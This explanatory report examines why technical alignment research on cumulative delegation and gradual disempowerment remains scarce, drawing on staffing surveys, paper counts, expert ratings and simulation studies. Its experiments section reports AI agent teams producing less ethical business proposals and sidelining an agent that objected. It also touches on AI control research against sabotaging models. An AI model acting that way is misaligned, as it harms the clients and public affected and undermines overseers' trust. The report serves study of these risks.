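# Why technical alignment research on cumulative delegation remains scarce

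## What cumulative delegation is and what research on it would study

Cumulative delegation is the transfer of decisions from people to AI systems over many separate steps, considered as a whole. For example, a hospital might let software rank its waiting list. A ministry might let an AI system draft replies to complaints, and a year later let it draft the guidance behind those replies. Each step may be sensible, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes people delegating through countless small decisions that each seem rational in isolation. The concern is that enough of these steps could leave people with little influence over institutions they depend on. Human influence here means people's practical ability to set, contest and reverse the decisions that shape their lives.

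Technical alignment research is the scientific and engineering work on making AI systems act as people intend. The field has grown fast, yet few of its researchers work on cumulative delegation. The problem is also unusual for the field, because people can lose influence through cumulative delegation even when every system does as its user asked. Alignment researchers mostly worry about a system that departs from its instructions, for instance by lying about its work or pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

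### When every system obeys

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from an organisation that gives career advice on large global problems, illustrates the process with a story. A financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders. The firm does well, so its competitors follow. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI advisers, and the share price falls because the AI had the better business strategy. Government officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them. No AI goes rogue in the story, and the early adopters experience only success.

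A careful institution could hand over most of its decisions through a series of small changes. Suppose an agency rejects any change that hands over more than 5% of the decisions people still make. If it approves $n$ changes that each hand over exactly 5%, people are left making $0.95^n$ of the decisions they made at the start.

| Approved changes | Share of decisions people still make |
| --- | --- |
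| 1 | 95% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 60 | 5% |

No step breaks the rule, and each takes fewer decisions than the one before. If people began with 1,000 decisions a month, the first change takes 50 of them and the thirtieth takes about 11. If the rule instead set a floor at 75% of the original decisions, the agency would have to refuse the sixth change. But someone must keep a running total to apply that rule, and an agency that reviews changes one at a time has no need of one. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for running mixed teams of people and AI agents, calls for each team to keep a registry of everything it has delegated, partly on the grounds that organisations under pressure to be productive ratchet delegation upward.

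The example treats decisions as countable and equally important, but real ones are neither. An agency whose staff make only 21% of the decisions may still be firmly in charge if that 21% includes the budget and the power to cancel everything else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. A count can also overstate how much control people have. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of people who keep nominal authority over a task without meaningful control of the result. An official who approves every recommendation without reading it would still count as the decision-maker in the agency's figures.

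The share of decisions delegated matters, but so does whether people could take the decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) emphasize the second factor in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They argue that delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement, but that disempowerment becomes permanent when those no longer offer a realistic way back.

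The definition also leaves open who gains the influence that people lose. It might go to nobody in particular, or to the owners of the systems. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, imagined people handing more and more decisions to tools from the same two companies, whose owners would gain influence that nobody had voted to give them.

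### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that such transfers, with the economic, political and cultural changes they bring, could end human influence over society without any AI rebelling. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They begin by asking why economies, states and cultures currently serve people as well as they do.

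Part of the answer is that people steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The authors think the larger part is that the institutions have needed people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP and payments for labour around 60%, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Citizens tend to have less influence over a state funded by oil revenue instead of taxes. Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. The authors think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

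Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones, but AI may come to do the complex ones too, which could remove the need for human labor. Firms that insist on close human oversight will then lose ground to firms that do not, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. Once a state raises most of its revenue from AI systems' profits, it has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. Officials could bring this about without wanting it, just by responding to their incentives.

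Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between these institutions can do harm as easily as good. The state could step in if the economy stopped serving people, but industries can also influence the state: the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one institution can also weaken people's influence over another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, household budgets would recover, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes, and they would lose one of their oldest means of pressure on it. The problem would move from the economy to politics, where the same competitive forces are at work.

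"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less influence over what happens. In the severe one, they struggle to secure land, energy or food in an economy that no longer produces for them. Both can happen even if each AI system meets its local goals. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, argued that even an AI perfectly aligned with its owner would not protect that owner from this kind of competition.

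The case rests on reasoning about incentives and on historical parallels. Critics dispute the mechanism, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is among them. The labour share that Kulveit and colleagues cite has stayed near 60% for over a century, so they are predicting a break from a long pattern. They say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Technical researchers have at least had the chance to hear this argument, because they presented a version at ICML 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

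The hypothesis concerns institutions. A related paper, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), examines how conversations with chatbots can distort a single user's beliefs, values or actions. It considers the process described by Kulveit and colleagues to be more permanent and more structural than these distortions.

### Four kinds of delegation

Five years earlier, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had supplied a vocabulary for locating the problem. (David Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.) They sort delegation by how many people hand over a task and how many AI systems receive it, with the people always named first. The everyday examples here are illustrations:

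- **Single/single**: a traveller asks one assistant to book a train ticket.
- **Single/multi**: a shopkeeper uses one system to order stock, another to set prices and another to answer customers.
- **Multi/single**: the residents of a block of flats share one system that controls the heating.
- **Multi/multi**: thousands of drivers cross a city, each following the directions of one of several competing navigation apps.

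An institution counts as a single person if it is united enough to act like one. Delegation by the agency with the 5% rule is therefore single/multi if the agency uses several systems, while delegation by a whole society is multi/multi.

Critch and Krueger observed that most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt with single/single delegation, in which one person delegates to one AI system. They thought this was a natural place to start, but that it would be misleading to stop there. If researchers find out how to make one powerful system serve one person faithfully, other people will want a share in controlling it, the developers will want to sell copies, and rival groups will try to build their own. Success will therefore lead, probably quite soon, to a world with many people and many systems.

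That world has its own problems. Navigation apps can give each driver the fastest route and still cause a traffic jam on a residential street that nobody wanted or planned. Critch and Krueger give the example of the "flash crash" in financial markets on 6 May 2010, which algorithms trading for competing owners helped cause. The goal also becomes harder to state. It is fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear with many people who disagree, so Critch and Krueger organised their agenda around "delegation" rather than "alignment".

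Progress on single/single delegation can make things worse for a time. The knowledge helps later research on harder cases, but it also makes products good enough to release, and companies may release them widely before anyone understands how they will interact. Critch and Krueger also set out an optimistic view, in which people coordinate through ordinary politics. People did this with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, 14 years after the scientific discovery. Critch and Krueger concluded that someone should work on multi/multi delegation in technical detail in case politics is not enough.

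The taxonomy classifies delegation by the number of people and systems involved, but not by how it builds up over time. It therefore doesn't distinguish a person who delegates one task to an assistant from a person who hands over a whole working life in a hundred small steps. Research on cumulative delegation would have to account for time. To study the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear, it would have to do so in the multi/multi case, where there is the least existing research to build on.

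### What technical research would study

One task is to measure cumulative delegation. The agency in the example needs a running total of the work it has handed over and a test of whether its staff could take that work back. For a whole society, Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

Research would also model how delegation changes over time. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) calls for models of the long-run collective dynamics of delegation, and mathematical work has begun on the much smaller case of one person who keeps using AI for the same kind of task. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) track the person's skill $\theta$ and the share of tasks $p$ that the person delegates, both measured from 0 to 1.

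$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\, p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\dot p = \kappa\, p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

In the first equation, the person's skill grows with practice on the tasks they keep and decays with the tasks they give away, with $\Delta$ setting the strength of the decay. In the second, delegation rises whenever the AI, whose skill is $\theta_a$, makes smaller errors than the person, and $\kappa$ sets how fast habits adjust. The system has two stable end states, one where the person has full skill and delegates nothing, and one where the person delegates everything and has no skill left.

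Small differences in how much a person delegates at the start determine which outcome occurs. Take an AI of skill 0.5, a person of the same skill, and $\Delta = 2$. The person recovers full skill if they start by delegating slightly less than a third of the tasks, but becomes completely dependent if they start slightly above a third. AI assistance can improve results at first and still leave the person worse off in the long run than having no AI, so anyone watching only current performance would get no warning. With a more capable AI, more starting points end in dependence.

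Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as a qualitative picture and do not fit it to human data. It describes an individual's skill, which is different from a ministry's power to reverse a policy. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) comes closer to the collective case. In its model, people also delegate because others around them do, and skill that has fallen close to zero recovers so slowly that dependence is nearly irreversible. The paper reports that human skill collapses once AI passes about 85% of human capability. That figure deserves little weight, because part of the evidence is a fit to school mathematics scores in 15 countries that uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and scores can fall for many other reasons.

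The remaining task is to design systems so that delegation stays reversible. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) proposes this for groups of AI agents. An authorised supervisor should be able to withdraw a power, keep it withdrawn while the agents adapt, and restore useful work afterwards. *Intelligent AI Delegation* instead aims to make each handover go well, but an agency could manage thirty handovers impeccably and still end up with 21%.

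Policy researchers start from who may delegate what and who enforces the limits. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on administrative law, which has long dealt with legislatures handing power to more expert agencies, for rules on when officials should delegate to AI and when people must stay involved. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. In the case of the agency, a legislature could impose the 75% floor. Technical researchers would have to count decisions in a way that departments cannot easily game, predict how fast the total will fall, and build the systems so that staff can resume the work.

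The border between technical and non-technical research is not sharp. Raymond Douglas, co-lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, listed open projects in *gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* in 2025. He grouped indicators with policy and kept the technical heading for work such as simulations of hundreds of interacting agents and a formal theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other. Measurement can still reasonably count as technical, since other researchers can check an indicator and find it faulty.

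Five views compete to explain why so few technical researchers do this work:

- There is nothing to test, because the process unfolds across whole institutions over years and researchers have no suitable object on which to run an experiment.
- Success cannot be measured, because without an agreed score nobody can show that one method protects human influence better than another.
- The problem belongs to no discipline, because it needs machine learning, economics and political science together, and no one field trains or rewards people for working on it.
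- Developers profit from delegation and so do not study it, because their income grows as customers hand over more.
- The scarcity is justified, because the hypothesis may be wrong, or because researchers can do more good on other problems.

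## How much technical research exists

In 2025, the research agendas closest to cumulative delegation took up the working time of about 10 to 25 people, and many of those people were studying something adjacent to it. Technical AI safety as a whole employed roughly 600 people, and possibly many more. The counts described here use the label "AI safety", which is slightly broader than technical alignment research. None of them has a category for cumulative delegation, so the estimate of 10 to 25 depends on which neighbouring categories one includes.

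### Staff by research agenda

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of published work into about 70 agendas and estimates the staffing of most of them in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE equals one person working full time. The largest is iterative alignment, which means training a model to produce outputs that its developers prefer. Most of the big AI companies have teams for this, and Arb Research put their combined size at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". That qualification is reasonable because the same training also makes chatbots more pleasant to use.

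Research on cumulative delegation would most naturally fall under "Multi-agent first", a heading that Arb Research added in 2025. It has six entries.

| Entry | What the researchers try to do | FTEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aligning to context | Fit AI to roles within existing human practices and institutions | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Base an AI's values on civic rules that people could agree to | 5–10 |
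| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Predict how many AI agents will behave together | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Test and audit groups of AI agents | 10–15 |
| Aligned to who? | Make AI reflect the values of many communities | 5–15 |
| Aligning what? | Treat institutions, markets and cultures as things to align | 5–10 |

The entries add up to 40–65 FTEs, but the real total is probably lower because some people appear in more than one entry. All ten people and groups named under "Aligning what?" also appear under "Theory for aligning multiple AIs".

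Most of this work is only loosely related to cumulative delegation. Game theory for AI agents deals with how the agents treat one another, and they could cooperate perfectly while people lost influence over all of them. The two most relevant entries are "Aligning what?", which covers whole institutions, and "Aligned to who?", where Arb Research filed *Gradual Disempowerment*. Together they account for 10 to 25 FTEs, the basis for the estimate at the start of this section.

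Even that overstates the amount of relevant research. The other papers listed beside *Gradual Disempowerment* include a dataset of different communities' preferences and a method for approximating political neutrality. These concern whose values an AI system should follow, but a system could follow everyone's values and still take over more and more of their decisions. The work listed under "Aligning what?" is mostly theoretical, such as Richard Ngo's attempt at a theory of agency that applies at every scale.

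A few relevant papers are listed under other headings. Been Kim and colleagues proposed a form of interpretability (the study of how models work internally) as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, and Arb Research listed it with other applied interpretability. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's work on AI systems that maximise a measure of long-term human power appears under corrigibility, the study of systems that accept correction. Searching by subject instead of heading therefore turns up more papers, but still only a handful in a collection of about 800 links.

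These numbers come from a quick survey. Arb Research's reviewers say they are not specialists in most of the agendas and spent about two hours on each entry. Some of their ranges are very wide, such as 10 to 100 FTEs for work on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. They asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best, but mistakes remained. A reader pointed out that three titles listed for the company AE Studio did not exist, although the links led to real work.

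The method also has a bias that matters more for this subject than for most. The reviewers collected papers that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, plus everything by about 120 known safety researchers, so they would probably miss a political scientist's paper on ministries that hand decisions to software. They also left out policy, societal resilience and what they call indirect risk. They say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which somebody can already write a paper. If researchers are still working out how to pose the problem of cumulative delegation, a survey like this one will miss much of their work.

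Cumulative delegation's 10 to 25 FTEs are about typical for a speculative agenda. Arb Research gives 3 FTEs for the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and between 1 and 10 for several other theoretical programmes. The agendas with more than 100 FTEs are ones like red-teaming, where researchers attack an existing model and see what it does.

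### Staff by organisation

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active technical organisations with a total of about 600 FTEs, up from an estimated 300 FTEs in 2022. Another 500 FTEs work on policy, advocacy and other non-technical matters.

Each organisation gets one label. "Multi-agent alignment" covers 11 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with 8 in computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's group and 3 at Softmax, a young company. "Lock-in risk research", which studies arrangements that could become impossible to undo, covers 2 more at Formation Research. Together, the two labels cover 13 FTEs, or about 2% of the technical field, compared with 122 at organisations labelled "interpretability".

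Giving each group a single label hides some of the relevant work. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has a group of 15 that is labelled reinforcement-learning safety. ACS, the group of the paper's co-lead author Jan Kulveit, has 5 people and is labelled "interdisciplinary". Adding both groups in full raises the total to 33, or about 5% of the field. This is surely too high, since Krueger has also co-written work on other subjects, such as how language models persuade people. The AI Objectives Institute, with 16 FTEs, is on the non-technical list, yet Arb Research names it under three technical agendas. The total is so small that reclassifying one organisation as technical can more than double it.

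The headcounts are informed guesses. The analyst based them on each organisation's team page, publications and staff on LinkedIn. Readers thought the figures for Anthropic (40) and Google DeepMind (30) looked too low. Another reader noticed that the estimates for earlier years had risen with each revision and suggested that the true current total might be 50 to 100% higher. The analyst attributed the revisions partly to a longer list of organisations and partly to a simpler model, which assumes that each organisation has always been its present size.

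Including staff at the big companies who were left out of the counts would make the whole field larger, but it would narrow the gap only if an unusually large share of them worked on cumulative delegation. Neither count provides evidence that they do.

### Papers at the main conferences

The three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and the middle of 2026. A study published in July 2026 used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as being about AI safety and assigned each of those to one of 17 categories.

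Interpretability is the largest category, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. No category covers the cumulative effects of AI on institutions, so a paper on that subject would most likely have been placed under multi-agent safety (45 papers), policy and governance (26) or strategy and forecasting (8). Even if all 79 papers in those three categories were about cumulative delegation, which is very unlikely, the subject would make up only 3.4% of safety papers.

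Research on cumulative delegation has remained scarce even as safety research overall has grown rapidly. The conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, even before that year's NeurIPS, and safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. About nine in ten of the 2,328 papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals for each category mostly reflect this recent growth, and the field's slow early years can't explain the scarcity.

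The growth also brought in different researchers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did. Most of the growth therefore comes from researchers outside the specialist organisations, who probably bring habits from ordinary machine learning. Interpretability and adversarial robustness suit those habits because a researcher can work on either with a model and a dataset.

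Conference papers are a poor guide to some kinds of research, though. The classification found only 9 papers on AI control, which aims to get useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to sabotage it. Yet Arb Research lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute among those working on control. Much safety research appears as preprints, reports and blog posts, and a new subject may take years to reach the conferences. The language model also had to separate safety from related classes such as reliability and fairness, and it could have put a paper on people's growing dependence on AI assistants in one of those. So a small number of conference papers is weaker evidence than it looks, but it agrees with the two staff counts, which have different weaknesses.

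### How worried experts are

Low research effort would be unsurprising if experts thought the problem was minor. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* provides expert ratings to compare with that effort. In this Delphi study, experts rated 24 risks over three rounds between September and November 2025, and read one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds.

The closest of these to cumulative delegation is "loss of human agency and autonomy". It covers both people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. Possible results include people feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape their own lives, or becoming mentally weaker. The category is so broad that one expert based a rating partly on suicides linked to the use of chatbots as therapists.

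The experts ranked loss of agency outside the top five risks by expected severity, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. The lowest of these five scored 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, so loss of agency scored no higher than 3.44. Each expert also picked up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, and loss of agency was again outside the top five, at or below 22%.

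The experts still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Only five risks stayed above 10% in that scenario, and loss of agency was not among them, so the experts put it between 5% and 10%. These estimates should be discounted because the participants were specialists in AI risk, and the researchers note that domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do.

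The study's design probably lowered the ranking of loss of agency. The researchers asked the experts about the next five years, while cumulative delegation could take decades. They also acknowledge that their severity scale may be easier to apply to a security disaster than to a gradual social change. Some of the concern may also have been recorded under centralisation of power, which was among the top five on both lists and could result from delegation to a few companies' systems.

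One participant picked loss of agency as a top concern because it would be "highly neglected over the next 5 years", a period that might hold most of the opportunity to prevent the worst outcomes. Another estimated a 10% chance that it would cause catastrophe without new precautions and a 5% chance with them, reasoning that cheap precautions seldom address gradual disempowerment.

The mismatch between research effort and expert concern is moderate, and other risks have one too. Weapons and cyberattacks worried more experts than anything else, yet the conference classification found only three papers on biological risk. Researchers may be choosing subjects they can study rather than those that worry them. The Delphi researchers also suggest why concern might not call for technical work. In discussing risks that persist despite precautions, they cite the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*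 and conclude that technical safeguards on individual models cannot resolve these dynamics. They see the remedies in competition policy, labour protections and governance.

### What researchers say should come next

A list of research priorities can show where a field is heading before staff and papers follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Casper and Mindermann (2026) as lead writers, is one such list and covers only technical research. It drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including some from AI companies, universities and governments.

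The report names three urgent priorities: the rapid growth in misuse, the safety of powerful models that anyone can download, and AI systems that resist testing and oversight. It also gives more detailed research tasks for seven policy areas, from biological security to children's safety. None is about people's influence over institutions. The closest is loss of control, but its tasks concern the behaviour of AI systems and the companies developing them. They include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

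The report discusses gradual disempowerment in a short passage at the end of its section on assessing loss of control. Casper and Mindermann treat it as one way to lose control, and see value in understanding how it might happen and in "informed conversations" about keeping human control over institutions. They name no experiment or measurement there. For cyberattacks, by contrast, the report recommends harder tests of what models can do, faster repair of vulnerabilities and shared reporting of incidents.

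Consensus documents favour subjects on which many people already agree, so they were unlikely to give a chapter to a hypothesis from January 2025. The hypothesis has become respectable enough to be mentioned, but a researcher or funder looking for a project would still find very little to act on.

In the report, Casper and Mindermann are more direct about AI's effects on society in general. They call the assessment and forecasting of these effects "greatly under-emphasized in current research", and attribute this to the difficulty of studying effects that lie in the future and spread through whole systems. The effects of cumulative delegation are hard to study for the same reasons.

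### Does the work exist under other names?

These counts all start from AI safety, but other fields arguably already study cumulative delegation without using the term. Researchers in human-computer interaction study how people come to rely on software. Automation specialists have studied pilots and plant operators for decades, including what happens to their skills when a machine does most of the work. Economists study which tasks machines take over and how this affects jobs and wages.

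The counts can't refute this reply, because they would miss most of the research in these other fields. Arb Research's search terms exclude work that doesn't mention AI safety or alignment, and these fields mostly publish outside the three machine-learning conferences. The reply succeeds only if a substantial share of that research is about totals over time, and the counts don't measure that share.

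At the agency with the 5% rule, a specialist in human-computer interaction could find out whether officials read a recommendation before approving it, and an economist could work out how many posts the agency no longer needs to fill. Both results would be useful, but outside research would also need to establish how many of the agency's original decisions its staff still make, and whether they could take the others back.

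Research on such totals appears to be rare. Casper and Mindermann's examples of real-world studies include estimates of the growth in abusive deepfakes, research on AI and the labour market, and experiments on whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. One study tracked discussions of emotional dependence on ChatGPT in an online forum and saw a sharp rise almost six months before journalists reported it. This study comes fairly close because it follows dependence in a large group over time, but it measures attachment to a chatbot, not the transfer of decisions.

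Park, Kim and Han's use of internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation also suggests that no other field was recording delegation directly, since they would have had less reason to use a stand-in if one had been. These are only a few examples, and a proper search of the economics and automation literature could find more.

The best evidence for the reply comes from the Delphi study, which asked participants which of 24 risks they had expertise in. Of the 272 experts, 127 named loss of human agency and autonomy, tying it for third place. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk, so their expertise may not be technical. Still, 127 people is at least five times the 10 to 25 FTEs on the nearest technical agendas, and the sample covers only a small part of the world's experts. Many people evidently know something about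 the problem, though few do technical research on it.

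## The view that there is nothing to test

A researcher who understands cumulative delegation and wants to study it may still have nothing to run an experiment on. Alignment researchers mostly experiment on models, which they can copy, reset and question thousands of times. People would lose influence through delegation over many years, across ministries, firms and hospitals that researchers can't copy or reset. If this is the main reason for the scarcity, more concern won't produce much research until someone finds something suitable to experiment on.

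### Where an ordinary experiment breaks down

Suppose a team suspects that a chatbot agrees with its users too readily. The team asks the chatbot 1,000 questions, each from a user who claims to believe a wrong answer, and the chatbot agrees with the wrong answer 300 times. The team then trains it on examples of polite disagreement and asks 1,000 new questions. If the chatbot now agrees with only 60 wrong answers, the training has probably worked. Other researchers can repeat the test on the same chatbot within days.

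The numbers are invented, but many alignment experiments do take a model, elicit a failure, apply a fix and measure again. Much of the mainstream work that Arb Research catalogues supplies the fix, by retraining a model, adjusting its internal activity while it runs, or removing dangerous knowledge from it.

The agency with the 5% rule has approved thirty changes, each with its own AI system. The team tests the system that drafts replies to complaints. Its drafts are accurate, it declines improper requests, and it stops when an official overrules it. The other 29 systems do equally well. The experiment fails at the second step because no system has a failure for the team to elicit. Yet the agency's staff now make only 21% of the decisions they once made.

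The remaining steps fail too. Retraining can't improve a system that already has a perfect score, so any fix would have to change the agency, for instance by imposing the 75% floor. To measure the floor's effect, the team would need to return the agency to its original state and run the same years again, or find a very similar agency and observe it for a long time.

Even testing each of thousands of agencies separately might miss the harm. An agency whose supplier fails could borrow staff from a neighbour that still does the work by hand, so its own delegation may be quite safe. But once every agency has delegated the same work, no neighbour has staff to lend.

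The usual definitions of "loss of control" also focus researchers' attention on the model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* observes that most writing on the subject concerns people's failure to constrain an AI system. People can also lose the ability to set and achieve goals even if no AI system gains control of anything. Testing a model's behaviour can detect the first kind of loss but reveals little about the second.

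### Groups of AI agents

The view is too strong if it means that researchers can experiment only on single models. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, ran all four steps on groups. They compared one copy of a model working alone with a team of copies with different roles, such as research director or cost analyst, on the same 12 jobs.

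In ten of the jobs, the agents wrote a business proposal for a client. Each job was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. Graders scored each proposal from 0 to 1 for how well it followed the principles Anthropic trains its models on.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 wrote proposals that were better for business but scored 0.48 lower on ethics than those of a single copy. Most of the gap remained when the researchers left out cases in which the single copy refused the job. Human raters also preferred the single copy's ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38. In the transcripts, agents with narrow tasks such as financial projections ignored ethical questions. When an agent objected, the others stopped emailing it.

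The researchers' fix was to switch to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. This shrank the gap in the proposals to about 0.05 and nearly closed it in a task on treating hospital patients. The gap stayed at 0.14 in a task on recommending news articles, because the newer model improved the single copy and the team equally. Two OpenAI models showed no comparable gap overall.

Shen and colleagues therefore found a failure that testing the single model would have missed, and measured how far one remedy reduced it. But their teams contain no people, so nobody in them can lose influence. Each team also disbands after one job, while the agency's problem builds up over thirty changes. To study that problem, researchers need a test object that lasts longer and includes people, or something that stands in for them.

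### Simulated societies

In May 2025, Raymond Douglas proposed simulating "entire civilizations" of AI agents to study which ideas spread through them and whether groups of agents can escape a bad but stable arrangement. He also wanted tools that would make these experiments very easy to run.

Researchers have since built some fairly elaborate simulated societies. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes 100 AI agents in a simulated town based on a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, ran businesses, bought food and could set prices and pay wages, and the software tracked every rupee. Most of the study's 91 runs lasted two simulated weeks, and one lasted 26.

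In one comparison, the researchers raised the flow of tourists twelvefold. Business revenue rose 4.6-fold but wages barely moved, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. This happened because the agents hardly ever used their power to change anything. They set a price about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions. Their inaction produced what looks like gradual disempowerment on a small scale, with an economy that grows while its workers' share collapses.

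The agents also didn't spend money the way people do. The researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 agents chosen at random, and after 13 simulated days the agents had spent only 3–4% of it. Human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. The comparison is rough because 13 days is a short time to spend a windfall, but the difference is large. An economist who used this town to predict how people would respond to a state income paid from taxes on AI would probably get the wrong answer.

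Two other results matter for anyone who wants to simulate delegation. Replacing the underlying model changed every outcome the researchers measured. The length of the run also mattered, because the agents' wealth ranking changed slowly. Its correlation with the starting ranking was still 0.96 after two weeks, but fell to 0.83 by week 12 and reached 0.75 in the single 26-week run. Most studies of this kind stop after a week or two, which would be a serious flaw in research on effects that accumulate.

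A simulation can also match people's overall behaviour while getting the individuals wrong. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to repeat a large experiment in which human volunteers chose in each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours in a network. They tried nine models and kept the one whose overall cooperation came closest to the human result. Cooperation in the simulation fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people.

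The AI agents were too alike. On a grid network, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, while the AI agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of only 7. The agents also responded differently than people did to what their neighbours had just done. Adding some agents that chose at random made parts of the simulation more realistic but didn't correct this.

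This lack of variety could matter a great deal for delegation, because a few officials who refuse to use the software may be the reason an agency can still take its work back. A simulated agency whose officials all behave much alike might lose that ability sooner than a real one, or never lose it.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had AI agents play ten rounds of a game in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other. They described the same personality to the agents in prose, in a bulleted list or in a table. Changing only the format shifted the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points with one model, while the same change shifted it by one point with another. Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should check each claim against reasonable variations in the set-up, with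 the strictest checks for claims about policy.

Better models and more careful checks could reduce these problems, but it will be harder to account for how people change as they delegate. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* argues that human behaviour is not a fixed baseline, because the tools people use to make decisions also shape their habits and norms. A simulation that closely matches an official today may be poor at predicting that official's behaviour after five years of approving an AI system's drafts.

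These doubts apply when an AI agent stands in for a person. Douglas also wanted to use simulations to learn how AI systems affect one another, and in those simulations the agents can represent AI systems instead of people.

### Small competitive settings

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents in this second way. It simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant that acted without asking for approval. Each user chose one of three models and told it to behave either selfishly or for the common good. The model then wrote a strategy, turned it into code and played on the user's behalf.

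In one of the three games, every assistant has one unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the group, so assistant $i$ receives

$$\pi_i = \frac{2n_c}{n} + d_i$$

where $n$ is the size of the group, $n_c$ is the number of contributors, and $d_i$ is 1 if the assistant kept its unit and 0 if it contributed. If everyone contributes, each assistant gets 2. If nobody does, each gets 1. But an assistant recovers only $2/n$ of its own contribution, which is half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64.

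After each set of games, users compared results and tended to copy the model and instruction of someone who had done better. In the larger groups, users settled on mostly selfish instructions, and everyone got poor results. No assistant had malfunctioned or disobeyed. The harm existed only at the level of the whole population, but the researchers could still measure it.

The outcome isn't very surprising, since the rules of such games reward selfish play. Willis and colleagues say their analysis shows where competition pushes a population but cannot predict how fast a real one would move. The users in their analysis also start with everything delegated and never decide whether to take it back. Other small games leave out much of what real communities rely on. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), cooperation among AI agents was fragile when some had more power than others, but the experiment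 had only four agents, and they couldn't talk, punish one another or form alliances.

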